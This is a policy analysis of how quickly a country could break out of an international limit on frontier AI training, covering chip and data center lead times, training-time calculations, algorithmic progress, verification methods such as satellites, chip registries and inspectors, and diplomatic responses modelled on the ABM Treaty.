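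The table gives rough lead times for the main routes.

| What the country starts with | Pacing item | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI chips, and no chip industry anywhere to supply them | Rebuilding the industry | A decade or more |
| Access to chipmaking equipment | A new leading-edge factory | 4 to 5 years |
| An existing chip factory | New equipment for it | About 2 years |
| Enough chips, but nowhere to run them | A data center and its power supply | 4 months at the very fastest, usually 1 to 3 years |
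| A large working data center | Research and training | Days to months for the training run, plus the research |
| A capable trained model | Research and further training | Possibly weeks |

### Building the hardware from scratch

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, estimates that a new leading-edge chip factory takes four or five years to build, including permits, and that upgrading an old one takes about two years, largely because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Most of this equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A country that ASML refused to supply would need much longer. Scher and colleagues think that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild.

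China shows how much a chip shortage can slow a country down. Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, is short of the fast memory those chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China's usable supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's.

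These are good reasons to doubt that China could soon match the United States in total computing power. They are weaker evidence about breakout, because a country could train one dangerous model with less than half of Nvidia's output, and it may already have enough chips to do so.

A country with chips but no suitable building would first have to build a data center. Epoch AI estimates that most large ones take one to two years and very large ones one to three. For sites that use a gigawatt of power, GlobeSt (2026) reported Epoch's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years. xAI set the record with its Colossus data center. The company says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built Colossus in 122 days, after others had told it to expect 24 months, and doubled the number of chips in another 92 days.

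Its successor, Colossus 2, was also built quickly. Epoch AI's records show no computing capacity there at the end of February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October 19, less than eight months later. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing data centers.

Once the building is finished, a data center also starts working much sooner than the Soviet radars, which needed years of further work. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between the completion of a data center's roof and the start of operation, unless the site still lacks cooling or power. Data centers use mass-produced equipment that engineers have installed many times, whereas Pechora was the first radar of its type.

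A data center's power supply can take longer to build than the data center itself. Epoch AI allows two to three years for a very large power plant, and the biggest American plants have historically taken two to six. AI's total power needs could strain all but the largest countries. Thirty gigawatts would be about half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But the largest single site in November 2026 had a capacity of about one gigawatt, somewhat more than the average demand of the city of San Diego, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A government in a hurry could get that much by cutting off other users, so scarce power is a bigger obstacle to a long race than to a single breakout.

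A country might also have stockpiled chips, much as Kim Holmes imagined the Soviet Union hiding interceptors in warehouses. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators might be unable to identify the owners of about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. That is nearly enough for a site the size of Colossus 2, though these chips probably belong to many owners.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses construction times to decide how much notice a country should give before withdrawing from an agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data center. Members should be able to withdraw before the data center is finished, so he recommends a notice period of four months, about the time it took to build Colossus. The ABM Treaty required six months. A shorter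 notice period lets members respond sooner to outsiders, but it also gives them less warning when another member leaves.

### The data center that is already running

A country that already has a large data center avoids most of this construction time. It could have built the data center openly to serve paying customers, without breaking any rule. When it decides to break out, it already has the component that is slow to build, as the Soviet Union did with its early-warning radars.

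A data center is probably a better head start than the border radars were. American agencies never agreed on whether the radars could manage a nationwide battle. An AI company uses the same chips to serve customers and to develop stronger models, as Gan notes, and switching them from one use to the other mostly means running different software.

One exception is that a large training run needs fast connections between thousands of chips, which answering customers' questions may not. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could limit the speed of these connections to make permitted work easier to tell from forbidden training. Such limits could also slow a breakout. They would work a little like the ABM Treaty's rule on where early-warning radars could be built, which still let the radars give early warning but made them harder to use for a nationwide missile defense.

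How long the training itself takes is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

A training run of 10^26 operations then takes:

10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

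In September 2024 that was the largest AI data center in the world. By Epoch AI's count, the record has since doubled every seven months. Colossus 2 is now the largest, with the equivalent of 1.1 million to 1.5 million H100s, depending on the Epoch listing. With the lower figure, the same run takes 2.6 days.

Here are the times for other training runs at the same 40 percent:

| Operations in the training run | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
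|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (the cap in the draft treaty) | 7 hours | 38 minutes |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 2.6 days |
| 10^27 | 9.5 months | 26 days |
| 10^28 | 8 years | 8.6 months |
| 10^29 | 79 years | 7 years |

The largest data center could therefore pass the proposed cap in less than an hour. But if a country wants a capability that takes 10^29 operations, that site would be far too small, and the country would have to combine many sites or build more. People disagree about breakout time largely because they disagree about which row of this table matters.

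The smaller data center is roughly comparable to what China has at a single site. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in four to five weeks. Epoch AI estimates that another Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, has about 130,000.

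The training run is only part of a breakout, however. Researchers first have to prepare data and run smaller experiments, and afterwards they have to train the model further for particular tasks and test it. Crews could build the parts of a missile defense at the same time, but researchers have to do much of this work in order, so the times add up.

Suppose the preparation takes two months and the work after the main run takes one. The breakout then takes about four months with 100,000 chips and a little over three with 1.1 million. Having eleven times as many chips saves less than a month because research now takes up most of the schedule.

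A country could do some of the research in advance. If the agreement limited only large training runs, its scientists could lawfully prepare the data and test their methods on small models before the country decided to break out. Another slow part of the work would then already be done, and it would be harder to photograph than a data center.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a model takes 29 days to train on 100,000 chips today, an equally capable one would take about 10 days on the same chips next year, 3 days in two years, and 1 day in three.

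Bigger data centers make the decline steeper. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continued, the time to train a given capability at the largest site would fall about tenfold a year:

3.3 × 3 = 9.9

An international limit would presumably slow both trends, but one that capped only the size of training runs might leave algorithms improving at much the same pace. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then fit under a cap of 10^24 in a little over four years:

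ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years

After that, a country could reach it without breaking out. This would take 6.6 years if the number of operations needed halved each year, or two years if it fell tenfold each year.

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery might come without warning, and it would cut a 29-day run to about 4 days.

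For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence and let officials lower the cap quickly. They think the ban could work partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The ban is one of the most controversial parts of their plan, and they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without it, though, the cap would become much less effective within a few years.

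An agreement might slow the improvement of algorithms even if it didn't ban research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and Epoch AI expects that they would run fewer or smaller experiments if computing growth slowed. But a cap on the size of training runs wouldn't necessarily have this effect, because researchers could still use the chips for many small experiments.

### Starting from a trained model

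A country could start from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, and no treaty can recall them. The draft treaty would instead limit further training of older models to 10^23 operations.

Further training of an existing model usually takes much less computing than the original run, so a smaller data center is enough. With 1,000 H100s, a country could do 10^24 operations of further training, ten times the proposed limit, in 29 days, the same time the earlier example took with 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but are unsure about those with 1,000.

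The draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips, if they used a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic, would take two years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations for training a new model. At the same speed, the chips would reach the limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model in about ten weeks.

It is less clear how much a country would gain this way. Scher and colleagues see early signs that developers can get large improvements without huge training runs, particularly from models that use more computing power on each answer. The starting model matters more than the data center if those methods keep working, but a country that wanted to get well ahead would still need a large training run if they stop producing gains.

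Breakout would be fastest if the dangerous model already existed and the agreement only restricted its use. A country with a copy and the chips to run it could break out almost immediately. Scher and colleagues therefore want development to stop before anyone trains such a model, including one that could automate much of AI research.

### Why breakout time can shrink during a pause

Plan A would start its pause much later, when AI is already as good as top human experts, so a country that broke out would have those models to help with its research. Gan has calculated how long a lagging country would need to catch up if it advanced in secret while the leader stayed paused.

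In his example, the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows. Copying closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the follower gets closer. The follower therefore needs twelve months to catch up.

Data centers keep growing during the pause, however. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a year the follower's own research can go twice as fast, and after two years four times as fast. Copying doesn't speed up, so the total falls more slowly:

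| When the follower breaks out | Time to catch up with the paused leader |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After one year | 8.6 months |
| After two years | 5.7 months |

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months at the start.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time both come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, though the lag is close to Finke's figure of about seven months between the United States and China. A follower that catches up may also fail to stay ahead. In Gan's example, the leader reaches the final milestone first even if it waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the start. The temporary lead matters only if the follower can do something decisive with it.

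If a pause stops AI development but lets countries keep installing chips, each month of it shortens the time a state would need to break out. Development is also faster once the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a developer resumes with more computing power than it had when it stopped and passes the later milestones more quickly.

### Weeks, months or years?

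The time needed to make chips and build data centers is one reason to expect a breakout to take months or years. Leading-edge chips come from very few factories, and a gigawatt data center usually takes more than a year to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. A state could not avoid these delays if a decisive advantage required much more computing power than anyone has now.

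People who fear a breakout within weeks point to the chips already running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that their draft allows too short a breakout time by letting existing chips stay in use. They accept this risk so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to stop a violator in time.

The need for hardware would probably delay a state without a large data center by a year or more. It would delay the United States little and China somewhat more, since either could train a model of 10^26 operations within weeks at a single site. The remaining delay would come from research. If the goal is a model clearly better than those of its rivals, several months is a reasonable guess, but that depends on how much of the research the state has already done and how much AI itself can do.

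An agreement can lengthen breakout time by removing the components that take longest to build, as American negotiators tried to do with the radar at Krasnoyarsk. Destroying AI chips would work the same way, but it would be much more disruptive than losing a radar would have been for the Soviet Union, because hospitals, businesses and the everyday tools of more than a billion people may depend on the same chips.

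The draft treaty would let governments limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, so that no country could build up a large surplus and then withdraw. The ABM Treaty did not limit interceptor production.

AI chips usually last only a few years, so strict production limits would shrink the stock over time. Better algorithms could easily outweigh this. If half the chips wore out over three years while the operations needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, the remaining chips could still train a model of that capability more than thirteen times as fast:

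0.5 × 3^3 = 13.5

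## Could monitors detect an AI breakout soon enough to respond?

A country might break out of an AI limit in about four months using a data center it already owns. A detection delay of about two years, like the one at Krasnoyarsk, would leave no warning, so monitors would have to notice within weeks. They could probably spot a huge new data center in time, but detecting that a known one has begun forbidden work is much harder because it requires people or instruments inside the building.

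Suppose a country needs a year to build a data center and another four months to develop its model. If analysts spot the site three months into construction, they have thirteen months of warning:

12 + 4 − 3 = 13 months

Now suppose the country already has a data center with 100,000 chips. The earlier example allowed two months for preparation, 29 days for the main training run and a month for further work. The preparation may look like ordinary research, so suppose monitors recognize the breakout a week after the main run begins:

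29 + 30 − 7 = 52 days

With 1.1 million chips, the main run takes only 2.6 days. It would be over before the monitors noticed, leaving them 26 days.

The times in this table are rough judgments, because nobody has tried these methods against a real breakout.

| Means of monitoring | What it could reveal | How soon | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large new data center | Months before it opens, if analysts search regularly | In use |
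| Electricity records | A large, steady use of power | Within weeks of the chips starting up, if the utility cooperates | Records exist, but sharing them internationally is only proposed |
| Chip registry | New chips that never reach a declared site | At the next stocktaking | Proposed |
| Inspectors | Forbidden work at a declared site | Days if they are always there, otherwise at the next visit | Routine for nuclear facilities, proposed for AI |
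| Devices in or beside chips | Computing the owner hasn't declared | Days or less, depending on how often they report | Early versions and designs |
| Whistleblowers | Plans and research as well as training | Unpredictable, possibly before training starts | Could start soonest |

### Finding a new data center

A country can photograph another's territory from space without its permission. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a fairly small building. In one test, an automated classifier identified every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

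Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take more than nine months to do 10^26 operations but only three days to do 10^24. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a limit on very large training runs than for enforcing the draft treaty's 10^24 cap. The 10-megawatt figure also assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

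Inspectors could use electricity records to help confirm a suspicion and decide where to look. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it couldn't tell from the load alone whether the power was going to AI, because factories and cryptocurrency mines use power in much the same way.

A registry would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. This is practical because few companies make the chips and their main components. It would be less useful for chips that owners already have. Researchers have linked about 78 percent of the AI chips produced so far to an owner, but have located sites holding only 15 percent of them. Governments would have to find the rest when the agreement began, but would not have to repeat the search if the registry worked after that.

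### Noticing a change inside a known one

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how monitors could check the use of known chips. Owners of thousands of AI chips would declare their chips and what they use them for, and monitors would check that the declarations are accurate and complete. The paper proposes six largely independent ways to do this and treats satellite images only as a supplement.

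Three of the six rely on technology. Security features inside a chip could record what it computes and sign the record so that nobody can alter it. Network taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts could compare it with what the declared work should produce. Sensors could measure how much power the chips draw. If the declared work accounts for only 70 percent of the computing that the power implies, the owner would have to explain the rest. Monitors could also rerun random pieces of the declared work on chips they trust.

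None of this was ready in mid-2025. Britain's AI Security Institute had piloted confidential safety tests using existing chip security features, but Baker and colleagues doubted that these features would withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. If the chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers could add sensors to existing chips, but might need millions of sensors. The best network taps would require new hardware around the chips. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* still described the methods for controlling known chips as unfinished.

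Inspectors are a simpler option, and seven of the eight proposals compared include them. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. This would shorten the detection delay more than any available device, but a country would have to let its rival's inspectors into some of its most valuable facilities.

The other three methods Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. These could start soonest and might reveal a breakout during the two months of preparation, before any forbidden training begins. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, including some for finding secret projects.

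Whistleblowing works best when many people know. By Baker and colleagues' count, the published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 people and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. Suppose 200 people know about a breakout and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given month, independently of the others:

1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87, or 87 percent

If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 percent. Colleagues on a secret project are unlikely to act independently, so both figures are probably too high.

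### How fast is fast enough?

Baker and colleagues note that monitors can generally detect violations sooner by checking declarations more often, but the cost rises roughly in proportion. If owners report every 90 days, a forbidden training run on 100,000 chips begins on average 45 days before the next report, which leaves two weeks of warning. Reporting every six days cuts the average delay to three days and leaves eight weeks of warning, but costs about fifteen times as much.

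Gan offers a way to set a target. Suppose monitors make discoveries at random but at a steady average rate. To catch nine breakouts in ten while there is still time to respond, their average delay can be no longer than the time available divided by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. For a four-month breakout and a response that takes one month:

(4 − 1) / 2.3 = 1.3 months

For the twelve months that Gan's follower needs at the start of a pause:

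(12 − 1) / 2.3 = 4.8 months

Deterrence can require much less. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovery within twelve months is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, even though detection takes 31 months on average. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The result also depends on made-up values for winning and losing the race, so it would be a poor reason to accept weaker detection.

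### Responses and the time they need

Baker and colleagues list the main responses to a serious violation. Other countries could stop complying too, impose sanctions or export controls, withdraw security guarantees or shared AI benefits, or launch cyber or military attacks. Finke also mentions the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action.

Their list gives no times, but sanctions seem unlikely to work within four months. Export controls could stop a country that is still waiting for chips but would do little about one that already has 100,000.

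Consultation could start within a day, and an inspection on demand might take a week or two if the agreement had already specified who could enter and what they could see. Neither would stop a breakout, but an inspection could establish whether one was happening. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could treat refusing an inspection as a violation in itself.

The draft treaty would let members go beyond sanctions to disrupt a dangerous project. An attack might take only days, but attacking a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so leaders would want much stronger evidence than a few weeks of monitoring is likely to give them.

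A country can resume its own AI development without anyone's consent, and this is the response in Gan's model. If the leader can restart immediately, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for almost nineteen months. A two-month delay in restarting reduces that to eleven months.

However, the threat to restart may not be believable. In the scenario behind Gan's model, an immediate race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with about 2 percent if both countries complete a three-year pause. At those odds, the leading country would rather keep waiting than race, even if it caught its rival cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Until then, a rival that understood this would have little to fear from being caught.

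The quickest response would be technical. Finke describes a proposal in which the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would cut response time to hours, but Finke assumes that no such system exists. It would also let rivals shut down the AI used by a country's hospitals and companies. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

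Governments may also take longer to choose a response than to carry it out. Five years after Americans first spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar, a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The radar was built slowly enough to allow for this delay. With a warning of 26 or 52 days, governments would have to agree on their response before the breakout began.

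### Buying more time

Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them at a monitored site. Theirs is the only one of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that would gather chips together. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch, and an operator could cut the power to a whole site from one point. But universities, hospitals and small companies that now run their own machines would have to move their chips or rent computing elsewhere, and trust the site's operator with their data.

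Another approach is to limit the size of each cluster, a group of chips that work together. Two of the eight proposals would cap how fast a cluster can compute, one at 10^19 operations a second and the other at 10^20. At 40 percent efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would take 29 days at the higher cap and 290 at the lower. The lower cap would add almost nine months to a breakout, provided the country couldn't quickly connect its clusters. William Burns asked how long it would take to convert the Krasnoyarsk radar back, and inspectors would need to ask the same kind of question about connecting clusters. Tight limits could also slow ordinary services, since companies often spread a large model over many connected chips.

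The main benefit of shutting chips down is faster detection. Any sign of activity at a site that should be idle is evidence of a breach, whereas monitors at a working site must distinguish permitted computing from forbidden training. Shutdown adds less to breakout time than it might seem, because the owner can switch the chips on again. Scher and colleagues propose that owners switch off only the hardware that inspectors can't verify, so they would lose only the ordinary work those chips were doing.

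### False alarms

More sensitive monitoring also produces more false alarms. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. Suppose monitors check 1,000 of them every month with a method that wrongly raises an alarm once in 1,000 checks. That makes twelve false alarms a year. If there is a 5 percent chance of a real breakout each year, and the method catches nine in ten, the share of alarms that are real is:

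0.045 / (12 + 0.045) = 0.004, or 0.4 percent

Now suppose monitors act only when a second, independent method with the same error rates agrees:

0.0405 / (0.012 + 0.0405) = 0.77, or 77 percent

This is a good argument for having several methods, though a lawful but unusual project might set off both alarms.

Baker and colleagues suggest handling an ambiguous finding in steps. Monitors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the owner switch off the chips during the investigation. This would be expensive for a company whose customers depend on the site, but it would pause the suspected work, so the investigation would no longer use up warning time, at least if that work was at a declared site.

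Some people would exaggerate weak suspicions because they would benefit from an alarm, such as a company that wanted to train larger models or an official who had always opposed the agreement. Trust would be low from the start. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

It is also unclear who would judge the evidence. Scher and colleagues propose a council led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate monitoring, but also want each country to verify compliance independently. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open who would run the system, what would trigger a response and how countries would settle disputes. In nuclear monitoring, the International Atomic Energy Agency judges compliance and leaves enforcement to governments, but Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence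 agencies.

American and Chinese intelligence agencies would therefore probably make the first estimates of an AI breakout, so the treatment of dissent matters. In the 1980s, secret estimates recorded disagreements that the administration's public reports omitted. An AI agreement could require its technical body to publish a probability and any dissents with each finding. Publishing these might show a violator where the monitoring was weak, so some of the reasoning would have to stay secret, but the body could usually still disclose that experts disagreed.

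### Where would a government raise its suspicion?

The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission where American and Soviet representatives discussed compliance and ambiguous situations, including interference with monitoring. Each side could volunteer information to reassure the other. Hansard (1986) records a British minister, Baroness Young, confirming that the commission's proceedings were confidential, so in principle a government could explain itself in private.

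The commission seems to have worked fairly well at first. According to a later Los Angeles Times report, the Carter administration said in 1979 that in every case the United States had raised there, the Soviet Union had either stopped the activity or cleared up the concern. The administration was trying to get another arms treaty through the Senate, so it had reason to judge Soviet compliance generously. Everard's *ARMS CONTROL DISCOURSE* also describes the commission as particularly active under Carter. Reagan's first administration gave it a much smaller role, and public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder.

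The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar showed the commission's limits. Gertz reported that the United States had complained there, but more than three years after the radar's discovery, Baroness Young said that the Americans still had no satisfactory answer. Richard Perle argued that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, while "the problem is violations." He was right that it couldn't make a government admit a deliberate breach. But most early suspicions about AI would be ambiguous, and a confidential forum with technical experts would be a good place to discuss them if it could meet within days.

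The United States and China have agreed to a much looser arrangement. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI."

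The channel grew out of a proposal for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the proposal a few days before the summit. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). By November 12, the two governments were still developing the channel and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

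Unlike the Standing Consultative Commission, the incident channel has no treaty to interpret, so there is no limit for either country to breach. It is also mainly for governments to report trouble with their own models, which is easier than answering an accusation. A government that suspected a secret project could still use the channel to ask for an explanation, which might save days. But the announced terms don't oblige the other side to answer, admit inspectors or pause a data center during an inspection.
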